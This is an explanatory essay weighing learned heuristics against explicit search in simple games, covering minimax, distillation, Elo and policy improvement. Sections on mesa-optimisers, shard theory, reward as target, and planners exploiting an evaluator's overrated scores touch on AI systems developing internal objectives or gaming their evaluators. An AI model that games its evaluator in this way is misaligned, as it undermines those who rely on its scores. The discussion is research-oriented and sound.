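# Do learned heuristics beat explicit search in simple games?

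## What is being compared

Game-playing programs choose moves in two main ways. A program can use what it learned in training to pick a move from the current position alone, much as a strong player can see a good move at a glance. Or it can search through possible continuations, evaluate the positions where they end, and play the move that leads to the best one. The strongest chess programs do both, which makes it hard to tell how much each method contributes.

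The three recurring views are that trained judgement is enough if the training is good, that a program needs search to play well whatever its training, and that strong play needs both. Games suit this question because they have exact rules, a fixed goal and an indisputable result. The evidence comes from chess, Go, Hex (a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides), card games, Atari video games, Tetris and Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares). "Simple" here refers to the rules, so chess counts as simple even though it has far too many possible games to play them all out.

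### Positions, moves and trees

A *state* is everything about the current position that affects what can happen next. For chess, Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) lists the positions of the pieces, whose turn it is, whether the kings and rooks have moved (which affects castling), the last move made, and the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move. A *move* turns one state into another. A *policy* is any rule that gives a move, or a probability for each move, in every state. The rule need not be good. Shannon's first example was to number the legal moves and always play the first.

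The *value* of a state is the result a player can expect from it, counting a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. A *game tree* shows the ways a game can continue. Its root is the current state, each branch is a legal move to a new state, and each path continues until the game ends. A *ply* is one move by one player.

Chess involves no chance or hidden information, so every position is a forced win for White, a forced win for Black, or a draw. Working backwards from the ends of the game tree would show which. No machine can do this for all of chess, so a program needs some way to score positions before the game is decided.

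### Judgement acquired in training

Shannon wrote his scoring rule by hand. It gave 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, took off half a point for each weak pawn, and added a tenth of a point for each available move. He described some of these weights as rough estimates. A *learned heuristic* also scores a position or a move without simulating what follows, but its numbers come from training. In modern programs it is usually a neural network. A *policy network* gives each legal move a probability, and a *value network* estimates the expected result from a position.

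Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained three kinds of chess player on such networks, and their formulas make the differences exact. Write $s$ for the position, $a$ for a legal move and $s'$ for the position after it. The first player uses a policy network and takes the most probable move:

$$\hat a=\arg\max_a P(a\mid s)$$

This is *single-pass play*, because the network runs once. The second player gives its network the position together with one candidate move. The network returns a probability for each of 128 bands of win percentage, $Z$, and the player takes the move with the highest average:

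$$\hat a=\arg\max_a \mathbb{E}[Z\mid s,a]$$

The third player's network rates the positions that the moves lead to. Since the opponent has the turn in those positions, the player wants the one that is worst for the side to move:

$$\hat a=\arg\min_a \mathbb{E}[Z\mid s']$$

The second and third players use *one-ply look-ahead*: they score every legal move, or the position it leads to, and play the move with the best score. A typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, so they run a network about 30 times per turn. All three players are called *searchless* in the literature, although the third generates positions one ply ahead.

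Ruoss and colleagues generated their training data with Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine that uses search. It spent 50 milliseconds on each of 15.3 billion pairs of position and move, which amounts to about 8,864 days of computation on a single processor. Training a network to imitate a stronger or slower system is called *distillation*. It is a form of *amortisation*, which means doing computation during training so that the network can answer later without repeating it. A player that does no search at the board may therefore still depend on a great deal of search done beforehand.

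### What search adds, and how it goes wrong

*Explicit search* is a programmed procedure that generates future states, evaluates them and compares them to choose a move. For example, if a player has two moves, A and B, and its value network rates the resulting positions at 0.6 and 0.5 respectively, one-ply look-ahead plays A.

The player now searches one ply deeper. The opponent has two replies to each move, and the same network scores the four resulting positions, still from the first player's point of view.

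| Move | First sight | After reply 1 | After reply 2 | Worst case | Even average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

A competent opponent answers A with the reply that leaves a value of 0.3, and B with the reply that leaves 0.45, so the deeper search plays B. Shannon's example was an exchange of queens. Just after White captures Black's queen, a count of the pieces puts White a queen ahead, but Black recaptures one ply later.

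The search has replaced two estimates with four others, though, and its choice is only as reliable as those. Suppose the position the network scored at 0.3 is really worth 0.5. Then A is worth 0.5 against best play and B is worth 0.45, so the quick choice was right and searching one ply deeper led the player to the wrong move. The search scored the two moves 0.15 apart, so errors at the leaves (the positions where the search stops) reverse the choice if they add up to more than 0.15 in the wrong direction. The risk grows with the number of replies, since the lowest of many noisy estimates is often low because the network has underrated that position.

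How much search a player needs depends on how good its evaluation is. Nim, in which players take matches from piles, has a perfect evaluation. The player writes the size of each pile in binary, one under another, and counts the ones in each column. If every count is even, whoever moves next is in a losing position. For example, piles of 1, 2 and 3 become 01, 10 and 11, which have two ones in each column, so the next player to move is losing. A machine with this rule plays perfectly by looking one ply ahead. Shannon pointed out that the same would hold for chess if anyone had an exact evaluation for it, but he thought nobody ever would.

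### Minimax, expectimax and the price of depth

The rule that chose B is *minimax*. The player takes the maximum on its own turns and assumes that the opponent will take the minimum. For a search $d$ plies deep, with $f$ as the evaluation at the leaves:

$$V_d(s)=\begin{cases} f(s) & \text{if } d=0 \text{ or the game is over}\\ \max_a V_{d-1}(s') & \text{on the player's turn}\\ \min_a V_{d-1}(s') & \text{on the opponent's turn}\end{cases}$$

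Dice and shuffled cards call for a third kind of node, at which nobody chooses. There the search takes the average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

$$V_d(s)=\sum_o p(o)\,V_{d-1}(s_o)$$

Here $o$ is an outcome of the dice or cards and $s_o$ is the state it produces. Maximising over moves and averaging over chance is called *expectimax*. With an opponent's minimising turns included, the method is usually called *expectiminimax*, which *Learning to Play Stochastic Two-player Perfect-Information Games without Knowledge* (2023) traces to Michie in 1966. Usage varies, and *On the Evolution of the MCTS Upper Confidence Bounds for Trees* (2021), on the board game Carcassonne, uses "expectimax" for the two-player version as well.

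The two rules can lead to different moves in the same tree. If a fair coin decided what followed A and B in the example, A would be worth 0.55 and B 0.50, and the player should go back to A. A fallible opponent falls between the coin and a perfect opponent. Let $p$ be the probability that the opponent finds the better reply, which minimax sets to 1. Then A is worth $0.8-0.5p$ and B is worth $0.55-0.1p$, so A is the better move whenever $p$ is below 0.625.

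If each position has $b$ legal moves, a search $d$ plies deep reaches about $b^d$ positions, so the work grows exponentially with depth. Shannon's figure of 30 legal moves per chess position gives 900 positions at two plies, 810,000 at four and 729 million at six. In 1950 he estimated that a six-ply search would take more than 16 minutes per move at one evaluation per microsecond, a speed he thought very optimistic. For a whole game of 40 moves a side, he estimated $10^{120}$ continuations.

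Some methods reduce the work of searching. *Alpha–beta pruning* stops examining a move once one reply proves it worse than a move already evaluated. In the example, a program that has scored B at 0.45 and then finds the 0.3 reply to A can skip A's other reply. Pruning doesn't change the chosen move, and in the best case it cuts the work from $b^d$ to its square root, so the program can search twice as deep with the same effort. Other methods grow the tree unevenly. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), for example, extends the promising lines and averages the evaluations found below each move.

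Chance makes the game tree grow faster. Two dice have 21 distinct throws, so a game with 20 legal moves per throw multiplies the tree by 420 at every turn. The algorithm in *Study and Improvement of Search Algorithms in Stochastic Perfect-Information* (2026) reduces this growth by following one random outcome each time it moves down through a chance node. It still uses the weighted average when it passes values back up.

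### Searching and maximising are separate questions

*Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) defines planning as mentally simulating the consequences of possible actions and selecting the one that maximises expected value. The definition is natural for modelling how people think ahead, but it combines two properties that can occur separately in game programs. One is search, and the other is *expected-utility maximisation*, which means choosing the action whose possible outcomes have the highest probability-weighted value.

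| | Compares expected values | Does not compare them explicitly |
|---|---|---|
| **Little or no search** | A value network used greedily, as in the one-ply players of Ruoss and colleagues | A policy network's top move |
| **Explicit search** | Expectiminimax; MCTS with estimated results at the leaves | Minimax on a count of pieces; a search that stops at the first forced win |

The top row matters most for what follows. A greedy value network explicitly calculates an expected value for each move and picks the highest, with almost no look-ahead. In the players of Ruoss and colleagues, the network's probabilities describe which band Stockfish's estimate would fall into. A policy network need not compute any values. For example, BT4, a network from the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero, plays at grandmaster level using only its policy output, according to *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level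 Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026).

Minimax on a piece count looks out of place in the right-hand column, since it plainly maximises something. But it needs only a ranking of positions, whereas an average needs to know how far apart they are. Chess engines score in centipawns, hundredths of a pawn, and Ruoss and colleagues converted these scores to win percentages with the formula

$$\text{win\%}=\frac{100}{1+e^{-0.00368208\,\times\,\text{centipawns}}}$$

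A gamble with even chances of +1000 and 0 centipawns averages 500 centipawns, which is better than a certain +400, but its average win percentage is about 74, which is worse than the 81 for the certain line. If an opponent chooses between +1000 and 0 instead, a minimax player prefers the certain +400 on either scale, because 0 ranks below 400 on both.

The word "explicitly" matters in the table because the table sorts players by what they compute. The policy network of Ruoss and colleagues learned to copy the move that Stockfish rated highest, so its play approximates a maximiser's, although it compares no values when choosing a move. An observer could describe many players as if they maximised something, and coherence arguments in decision theory are about that kind of description.

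### Ratings

Most comparisons of strength use *Elo*, a scale on which the difference between two ratings predicts the score between the players. If A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, A's expected score per game is

$$E_A=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

with a draw counting half. A lead of 100 points predicts 64 per cent, 200 points 76 per cent, and 400 points about 91 per cent. Only the difference enters the formula. Adding 500 to every rating in a pool of players would alter no prediction, so the zero of the scale is arbitrary, and a rating has meaning only relative to the opponents who produced it.

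Chess ratings can mislead when they come from different pools of opponents. Ruoss and colleagues tested their largest network in blitz (fast games) on the website Lichess, where it reached 2895 against humans and 2299 against other programs. They suggest three possible reasons for the gap. Humans resign lost positions, while programs play on and give the network chances to fail to convert a winning position. The two groups seldom play each other, so their ratings may not be comparable. Programs may also be better at exploiting the network's occasional tactical mistakes.

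Ratings from different lists often appear side by side. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) lists the 2895 rating next to 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela Chess Zero, both from a rating list for computer engines. The rating formula would predict a score of nearly 99 per cent for Stockfish from the 757-point gap, but this prediction has no basis because the ratings come from separate pools. For a sound comparison, the players need to have played each other or at least shared opponents.

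### Four meanings of "outperform"

Even with sound ratings, one method can outperform another in at least four senses, and the winner may change with the sense.

Strength with unlimited time is the easiest comparison to settle and the least useful. A search that follows every line to the end of the game plays perfectly, and so does a "dictionary" that stores the right move for every position, an idea Shannon also considered. Neither can be built for chess, where the dictionary would need about $10^{43}$ entries.

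Strength per unit of play-time compute is how well a player performs with a given amount of calculation during a game. Researchers also call this calculation *test-time compute*. A player that doesn't search a tree can still do poorly on this measure, because a large network can use more compute per evaluation than a small one inside a fast search. Ruoss and colleagues say that their models are impractically slow and would do poorly in computer tournaments with compute limits.

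Measuring strength per unit of total compute means counting the compute used for training. Stockfish spent 8,864 days producing the network's training data. In that time it could have searched roughly 510 million moves at 1.5 seconds each, enough for nearly 13 million games at 40 moves a game. Training and running the network take further compute. Distillation on that scale makes sense for a network that will play a great many games, but very little sense for a single match. Search has a training cost too, since Stockfish evaluates its leaves with a small trained network.

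The last sense is reliability in new situations. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe a trade-off in people and animals: a habit-like system answers fast but needs earlier experience, while a system that simulates consequences is slow but can find good actions in states it has never encountered. Nearly every chess game soon reaches a position that no one has seen before. Only 1.33 per cent of the puzzle positions in Ruoss and colleagues' test appeared in their training data, yet the network solved most of the puzzles. An unfamiliar style of opponent or a changed rule is a harder test than a new position. A search program given the new rules still generates legal moves, but it scores the positions at the end of its lines with an evaluation made for the old game.

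## The case for learned heuristics

Supporters of learned heuristics make two claims that need different evidence. The first is that a network trained to play well will consist mostly of rules of judgement, with little or no search going on inside it. The second is that a player that relies on such rules will beat a player that searches. The first claim can be true even if the second is false, because a network made entirely of heuristics may still play much better once a programmer builds a search around it. Most of the arguments for learned heuristics support only the first claim. They are mostly about AI systems or human minds in general, so it takes some work to apply them to board games.

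### A fixed budget of computation

*Risks from Learned Optimization*, a paper on whether training can produce a network that is itself an optimiser, presents an argument that training should favour search. Difficult tasks require complicated behaviour, training tends to pick simple programs, and a very short search program can produce complicated behaviour. In chess, for example, a minimax program that follows every line to the end of the game fits on a page and never makes a mistake.

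Ivan Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, objected that this measures simplicity by the length of a program and ignores how long the program takes to run. The perfect chess program is short, but it would never finish computing its first move. A network has to answer after a fixed amount of computation. Vendrov's example allows 50 serial steps, 100 million multiply-adds per step (each one multiplication and one addition), and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. *Gradient descent*, the procedure that gradually adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its errors, optimizes for the best approximate answer within those limits. Computation used to generate and compare candidates can't be used to judge the position directly. Vendrov thinks that gradient descent's preference for short programs, if it has one, is too weak to outweigh that disadvantage.

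His budget comes to 5 billion multiply-adds. That is about 5.6 million for each of the 900 positions in a two-ply chess search, but only about 6,000 for each position at four plies. The limit on serial steps is tighter. Examining 900 positions one after another takes at least 900 steps, and the network has 50. Examining them all at once saves steps but leaves about 110 bytes of memory per position. Pruning would reduce the number of positions, but it requires examining moves in sequence, which uses more steps.

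Vendrov concludes that nobody really knows what kinds of program gradient descent finds. He thinks search is much less likely than people commonly believe, and that the result may well be "a diffuse bundle of heuristics". He allows for exceptions such as randomised mazes, which have few regularities for heuristics to exploit. His example of strong play without search is AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy video game StarCraft II, which he calls superhuman and thinks very unlikely to evaluate many possibilities before acting. He is less sure about the policy network of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, because that network learns by imitating the results of a search.

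In the comments, John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, disputed Vendrov's definition of search. Vendrov means a process that evaluates a number of candidates and returns the best one, while Wentworth means any general method that takes in a goal and returns a good plan. Wentworth points out that people solving hard problems spend most of their effort on subproblems and analogies and very little on listing options. A network could search in his sense with little computation, since it might need to evaluate only a handful of candidates. Another commenter expected training to produce a mixture, with learned heuristics making an internal search much more efficient. Vendrov agreed that networks may already do something like this, though he wouldn't call it very search-like.

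If Vendrov is right, networks for chess and Go should contain mostly pattern recognition, and networks for mazes and perhaps Sokoban should contain something closer to search. Testing this requires looking inside the networks, because a network that searched internally could also play well in a single pass. The budget argument doesn't apply to programmed search, because an engine that runs its network a thousand times per move has a thousand times the budget.

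### Computing the answer now or in advance

Beren Millidge put the difference between searching and learning in a more general form in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, which he wrote at the AI safety company Conjecture. A *direct* optimiser works out the best response to each situation as it comes up. An *amortised* optimiser uses a set of solved examples to learn a function from situations to answers, and then applies that function. For a game, the direct optimiser chooses

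$$\hat a=\arg\max_a U(s,a)$$

where $U(s,a)$ is the value that a search calculates for move $a$ in position $s$. The amortised optimiser first trains a network $f_\theta$ and then plays whatever the network returns:

$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_\theta\sum_i L\big(f_\theta(s_i),a_i\big),\qquad \hat a=f_{\hat\theta}(s)$$

Here $a_i$ is a good move in training position $s_i$, and $L$ measures how far the network's answer is from it.

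With unlimited computation, the direct optimiser finds the best move, while the amortised one perfectly models its training examples. Even then, the networks of Ruoss and colleagues, which learned from Stockfish's 50-millisecond evaluations, would at best reproduce those evaluations, mistakes included. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the rewards that follow its own actions, has no teacher whose mistakes it could copy, but Millidge notes that its training signals are indirect and often noisy.

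Millidge thinks that advanced AI will probably be mainly amortised, with some direct optimisation, because amortisation takes much less computation to run and people seem to work that way. For board games, however, he describes direct optimisation as extremely effective. He notes that MCTS needs only the rules of chess and enough computation to play arbitrarily well, whereas an amortised player would have to see millions of games. Planning is harder with very many actions, chance, or hidden information, the last because a planner that can't see the whole state must reason about all the states it might be in.

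On that reasoning, learned heuristics should compete best with search in card games and large video games, and worst in chess. The reverse pattern would count against Millidge's argument. He also expects neural networks to generalise poorly to positions very unlike their training data, so an amortised player that stayed strong in such positions would count against it too.

He also classes Q-learning as amortised, although a Q-learning program picks the action with the highest learned value. He counts a player as amortised if it doesn't simulate outcomes, and such a player can still maximise expected utility.

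### What reward strengthens

*Shard theory*, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner developed to explain human values, suggests how training might produce heuristics. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the research centre where Turner was a postdoc, gives the example of someone who sees a friend smile. The brain's reward system responds by strengthening the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. This leaves a *shard*, an influence on decisions that becomes active in particular contexts.

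Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, applied similar reasoning to reinforcement learning, chiefly to *policy-gradient* methods, which train a policy network directly. In the simplest of these, REINFORCE, the update after a move is

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha R\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

where $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is the probability the network gave to the move, $R$ is the reward that followed (say 1 for a win and −1 for a loss), and $\alpha$ is a small step size. A win makes the moves that preceded it more probable in similar positions, and a loss makes them less probable. The reward scales the change to the parameters, but the network need not calculate or predict it when choosing a move. If moving a rook to an open file (a column with no pawns on it) often comes before a win, training strengthens the tendency to do so whenever an open file appears.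 Many games of this could leave a network with a large collection of context-dependent habits and no representation of winning.

Turner disputes the argument that because training selects for reward, it should produce a player that pursues reward. He says training selects just as strongly for anything that reliably accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. He adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing creatures that try to maximise it.

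Turner's argument is weakest in small games. He accepts that some algorithms provably converge on the reward-maximising policy under certain conditions, but objects that those conditions fail in the real world, where no agent can safely try every action. A program for noughts and crosses can try every move, since the game has only a few thousand positions. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on the forum LessWrong, also records the writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. Turner suspects that the key factor is how much of an agent's computation comes from search when it chooses an action.

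In a later reassessment, he withdrew one supporting argument, that a system early in training knows nothing about reward and so has no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen. The argument fails for language models, which learn the concept of reward from text beforehand, but it still holds for a game network that starts from random parameters.

Shard theory implies that a network trained in this way may keep following the signs that used to accompany winning, even after designers separate those signs from the goal. If the network reliably chose the goal instead, that would be evidence against the theory. Neither result would show that heuristics play better than search. The theory also allows for planning, since shards can influence which plans an agent considers.

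### Searching for the evaluator's mistakes

Turner has also criticised search itself. In *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, Turner and Baker (2022) consider an agent that scores possible plans with an evaluator and carries out the highest-scoring one. The evaluator overrates some plans. As the agent considers more plans, the winner is more likely to owe its score to such an error, an effect decision theorists call the *optimiser's curse*. An agent that considers every possible plan will find the ones the evaluator overrates most. Turner and Baker accept that the effect is mild for an agent that considers only a few plans. Someone choosing between three research projects may pick the wrong one because of a bad mood, but is unlikely to suffer a disaster.

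A search that uses a value network to evaluate lines of play may steer towards positions that the network overrates. This would be a reason for learned heuristics to play better than search. If this effect dominates, a program with a fixed value network should stop improving, or get worse, as its search grows. Steady improvement would show that something else outweighs the effect.

Games limit how much a search can exploit its evaluator's errors. Turner and Baker include noughts and crosses in a list of tasks for which they expect a superintelligent planner to exploit any evaluator, but they mean a planner that can take a wide range of real-world actions. Within the game, the rules fix the legal moves and score finished games exactly, so a search that runs to the end has no errors to exploit. A chess search usually stops before the game ends, but considering the opponent's replies exposes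 some of the evaluator's mistakes. Whether more search helps or hurts then depends on the statistics of choosing among many noisy estimates.

### When ignoring information helps

Psychology provides evidence that simple rules can be more accurate than complex ones and take less effort to use. Gerd Gigerenzer studies *ecological rationality*, or which rules suit which environments. *Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) describes a rule called *take-the-best* for judging, for example, which of two cities has more people. Someone using it checks the clues from most to least reliable and decides by the first one that distinguishes the two cities, ignoring the rest.

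Across 20 data sets, take-the-best looked up 2.4 clues on average, while multiple regression, which weights and adds the clues, used 7.7. Regression fitted the known data better, but take-the-best predicted new cases more accurately. Tallying, which counts every clue equally, also beat regression. The explanation starts from a standard breakdown of prediction error:

$$\text{total error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}+\text{noise}$$

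*Bias* is the gap between the truth and a method's average answer over many possible training samples. *Variance* is how much the method's answer changes from one sample to another. A flexible method can represent more patterns, which reduces bias, but it also fits chance patterns in the sample, which increases variance. When Gigerenzer and Brighton fitted curves to samples of 30 daily temperatures from London, more flexible curves always matched the sample more closely, but a fairly simple degree-4 polynomial predicted other days best.

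Suppose a simple rule for estimating winning chances has a bias of 0.1 and a variance of 0.01, while a flexible method has no bias and a variance of 0.04. Leaving out noise, the simple rule's expected squared error is $0.1^2+0.01=0.02$, half that of the flexible method. With four times as much data, both variances fall to about a quarter and the errors become 0.0125 and 0.01, so the flexible method is ahead. Simple rules can also lose for reasons other than bias. In one artificial environment, take-the-best had no bias but still did worse than a more elaborate version of itself.

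Gigerenzer's work gives limited support to learned heuristics in chess. His rules ignore information, while a large chess network uses a great deal of it, so the network belongs with the complex methods in his comparison. Those methods included neural networks, which take-the-best beat at judging city populations. Chess also has plenty of data, since an engine can label billions of examples and a program can generate more by playing itself. Tetris is closer to his examples, because programs have played it well using a few features of the board.

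Gigerenzer doesn't claim that board games favor simple rules. Neth and Gigerenzer (2015), in *Heuristics*, recommend probability theory for *risk*, where people know all the options, consequences and probabilities, and heuristics for *uncertainty*, where they don't. In Fractal's interview *Human decision making in the time of growing automation*, he names chess and Go among the stable situations in which AI succeeds. But chess doesn't fit neatly into this division, because its rules determine the best move but nobody can calculate it. Gigerenzer and Brighton use chess to illustrate why both people and computers resort to heuristics.

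His argument is stronger when a player must predict a particular opponent from a few games. In the earlier example, move A was better than move B if the opponent found the best reply less than 62.5 per cent of the time. Suppose one player estimates that percentage from ten past replies, while another ignores the record, assumes the best reply and always plays B. Against an opponent who finds the best reply 70 per cent of the time, the first player wrongly chooses A in about 35 per cent of cases and averages 0.47, while the second averages 0.48. Against an opponent who finds it 50 per cent of the time, the first averages 0.54 and the second 0.50. The better rule depends on the opponents, which is consistent with ecological rationality. Both players consider the opponent's possible replies before choosing, so the second is still searching even though it ignores the record.

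## The case for explicit search

One argument for explicit search is a proof. Suppose a player, good or bad, knows exactly how well its way of playing does from every position. If it then looks one move ahead and always picks the move with the best value, it will do at least as well as before.

### The policy improvement theorem

Let $V^\pi(s)$ be the expected result of following policy $\pi$ from position $s$, and let $Q^\pi(s,a)$ be the expected result of making move $a$ first and following $\pi$ afterwards. The greedy policy picks the move with the highest $Q$:

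$$\pi'(s)=\arg\max_a Q^\pi(s,a)$$

The *policy improvement theorem* is that $V^{\pi'}(s)\ge V^\pi(s)$ in every position $s$. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits it to Howard in 1960.

To see why, suppose the player makes one greedy move and then goes back to $\pi$. This can't be worse than following $\pi$ throughout, because the best legal move is at least as good as the one $\pi$ would have made. By the same reasoning, making a second greedy move before going back can't hurt either. Adding greedy moves one at a time gives a player that is greedy for the whole game and does at least as well as $\pi$. If the greedy policy gains nothing in any position, $\pi$ was already optimal. A finite game has finitely many deterministic policies, so a player that keeps repeating the procedure, with exact values each time, eventually plays perfectly.

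Efroni, Dalal and colleagues (2018), in *How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, use a version of the theorem for a player that looks several steps ahead, which also does at least as well as the original policy. The guarantee doesn't show that searching six plies ahead is better than searching four, because it compares the player only with the original policy.

In a two-player game, the theorem treats the opponent as part of the environment. In the earlier example, a program that calculates its values against an opponent who finds the best reply half the time will switch to move A, which is wrong against a perfect opponent.

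Nobody can store exact values for every chess position, but a program can calculate the few it needs by *rollout*. It tries each legal move, lets its usual policy play both sides to the end of the game, and chooses the move with the best result. With 30 legal moves and 80 plies left, that takes about 2,400 runs of a policy network. If the policy always makes the same move in the same position, the results are exact values against an opponent that follows the same policy. In games with dice, the program averages many playouts. Bertsekas (2024), in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, describes rollout as a single round of policy improvement and credits it with much of the strength of the 1996 version of TD-Gammon, Tesauro's backgammon program.

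### What depth does to errors

The theorem doesn't cover a value network that makes mistakes, since the highest-rated move may be the one the network overrates most. *Plan Online, Learn Offline* (2018), a paper on controlling simulated robots, limits how much this can cost. Let $\varepsilon$ be the value function's largest error in any state, and let $\gamma$ be a discount factor below 1, so that a reward counts for less the later it arrives. A player that chooses greedily falls short of optimal play by at most

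$$\frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

For a player that looks $H$ steps ahead, the paper gives

$$\frac{2\gamma^H\varepsilon}{1-\gamma^H}$$

The factor of 2 appears because the player may overrate the plan it chooses by $\varepsilon$ and underrate the best one by $\varepsilon$. Both errors lie $H$ steps in the future, so discounting shrinks each to $\gamma^H\varepsilon$. The denominator comes from summing the losses over successive plans.

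This formula applies to a player that carries out all $H$ steps of a plan before planning again. The paper states it for a player that makes a new plan after every step, as game programs do. But such a player can lose $2\gamma^H\varepsilon$ at every step, for instance if each new plan puts off a good move until the following turn. For that player, the same reasoning guarantees only the weaker limit $2\gamma^H\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The table shows both limits for $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$.

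| Steps looked ahead | Greatest loss, carrying out each plan in full | Greatest loss, planning again at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.12 |

Depth helps in both columns, but only under the strong assumptions that there is one decision-maker, who can predict the consequences of every action and finds the best plan of length $H$. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) also allows for errors in the player's model and in its planning. A chess program has no model error because it knows the rules, but it may well miss the best plan when it skips lines that look unpromising.

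The discount is the assumption that fits chess worst. A win on move 80 counts as much as a win on move 20, so $\gamma$ is 1, both denominators are zero, and neither formula guarantees anything. Minimax doesn't shrink the worst-case error either. If every leaf estimate is within 0.05 of the truth, the value that minimax passes back to the root is also within 0.05, whatever the depth. Improvement is guaranteed only where the search reaches finished games, which it can score exactly. Any further benefit from depth in chess depends on how the network's errors are distributed, which only experiments can show.

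In one experiment in *Plan Online, Learn Offline*, a simulated humanoid had to get up from the floor. It did poorly when it acted greedily on its learned value function, but it got up consistently when it planned 64 steps ahead with the same function.

### Bertsekas on look-ahead

The control theorist Bertsekas makes a stronger claim for search. He treats one-step look-ahead as a step of *Newton's method*, which solves an equation by replacing a curve with its tangent at the current guess. When the guess is close enough, each step roughly squares the error, which makes a small error much smaller.

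His main illustration is a class of simple steering problems. In one, a program must bring a number $x$ to zero by adding some $u$ to it at each step, and each step costs $x^2+u^2$. Starting from $x=1$, the lowest possible total cost is 1.618. Suppose the program estimates the future cost from $x$ as $3x^2$, nearly double the true figure. If it looks one step ahead with this estimate, its total cost is 1.667, only 3 per cent above the minimum. An estimate of $0.1x^2$ is too low by a similar amount, but looking one step ahead with it results in a total cost of 5.81. Looking two steps ahead with the same estimate reduces the cost to 1.65.

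Bertsekas concludes that the quality of play depends mostly on the look-ahead done during play, and that training is secondary. For finite problems with discounting, a long enough look-ahead gives optimal play however bad the value function is. He notes that AlphaZero plays much better with search than its policy network does alone, and argues that search corrects the unavoidable imperfections of training.

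Bertsekas's theory supports the value of look-ahead better than it supports this ranking. In the steering problem, a slightly wrong $u$ makes the result slightly worse, whereas a chess move that is slightly off can turn a win into a loss. Bertsekas also notes that AlphaZero would fit his framework more closely if it faced a known opponent with predictable moves. AlphaZero's search also uses the trained network to evaluate positions, so its strength with search doesn't show how much the training contributed.

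### Hard positions

A policy network does the same amount of computation in every position, whether there is one sensible move or a long sacrifice to work out. A search can run longer when the position is difficult. Complexity theory gives a reason to think this difference matters.

Computer scientists study *generalised* chess and Go, played on $n$ by $n$ boards, to learn how the work grows with the size of the board. No known method plays either game perfectly in time that grows only as a power of $n$, such as $n^3$. A network that played perfectly, and whose size grew only as a power of $n$, would be such a method. We should therefore expect any network of manageable size to make a mistake in some position on large enough boards.

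An extreme example is an artificial game that starts with a random string of letters. Two players take turns adding A or B to the end, and after each turn a cryptographic hash function scrambles the whole string. After ten turns, one player wins if the first bit is 1, and the other wins if it is 0. A search can try all 1,024 sequences of moves and play perfectly. A learned heuristic has almost nothing to learn, because the hash function destroys any pattern linking a position to its result.

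These arguments settle little about ordinary chess. An 8×8 board has a finite number of positions, so Shannon's dictionary would play perfectly with a single look-up. Results about ever-larger boards don't rule out a compact substitute for the dictionary. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters holds 16 billion bits, far too few for a separate entry for each of $10^{43}$ positions, so it has to exploit regularities. We need experiments to find out how much of good chess those regularities cover. The network's errors may also fall in positions that never come up in real games. A search with a time limit has the same problem, since the time exact search takes grows exponentially with the size of the board.

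### Whether training favours search

The arguments so far are about search that a programmer adds. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked when training would produce a network that searches internally. Such a network, which they call a *mesa-optimiser*, looks through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. They don't expect one in noughts and crosses, where simple rules give perfect play. In chess, they think a plain Q-learning network with reasonable limits on computation would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search to play well.

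Part of their case is about generalisation. Training has to find heuristics that work in every situation the network may meet, while a search only has to find a good action in the current one. In their simple model, an environment has $N$ situations, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training supplies $P$ bits of optimisation, where each bit halves the set of remaining candidates. Building an internal search that supplies $x$ bits in each situation uses up $f(x)$ of them, and training divides the rest among the $N$ situations. The best amount of internal search is

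$$x^*=\arg\max_x\left(\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x\right)$$

Search helps more when the environment is more varied. Suppose $P$ is 10,000 and $f(x)=x^2$. With 10 situations, the best choice is $x=5$, which gives each situation 1,002.5 bits, compared with 1,000 without search. With 100 situations, the best choice is $x=50$, which gives each situation 125 bits, compared with 100 without search.

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions. For chess, the most doubtful assumption is that every situation needs its own policy. Chess positions have much in common, which is why the network of Ruoss and colleagues could solve puzzles it had never seen, so the effective $N$ is far below the number of positions. The model makes a better case for programmed search, because a programmer who adds a search gets the $x$ bits without using any training on $f(x)$. In a board game, that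 search can use the exact rules to determine which moves are legal and where they lead.

Their other argument, the compression argument that Vendrov disputed, is that training favours search because a short search program can produce complicated behaviour. For example, a general maze-solving program may be shorter than a list of every turn through one long maze. Training on a single maze might therefore produce a program that can solve any maze, if the training strongly favoured short descriptions. By the same reasoning, heuristic-guided tree search is a short description of good play across the huge number of positions in chess, Go and shogi.

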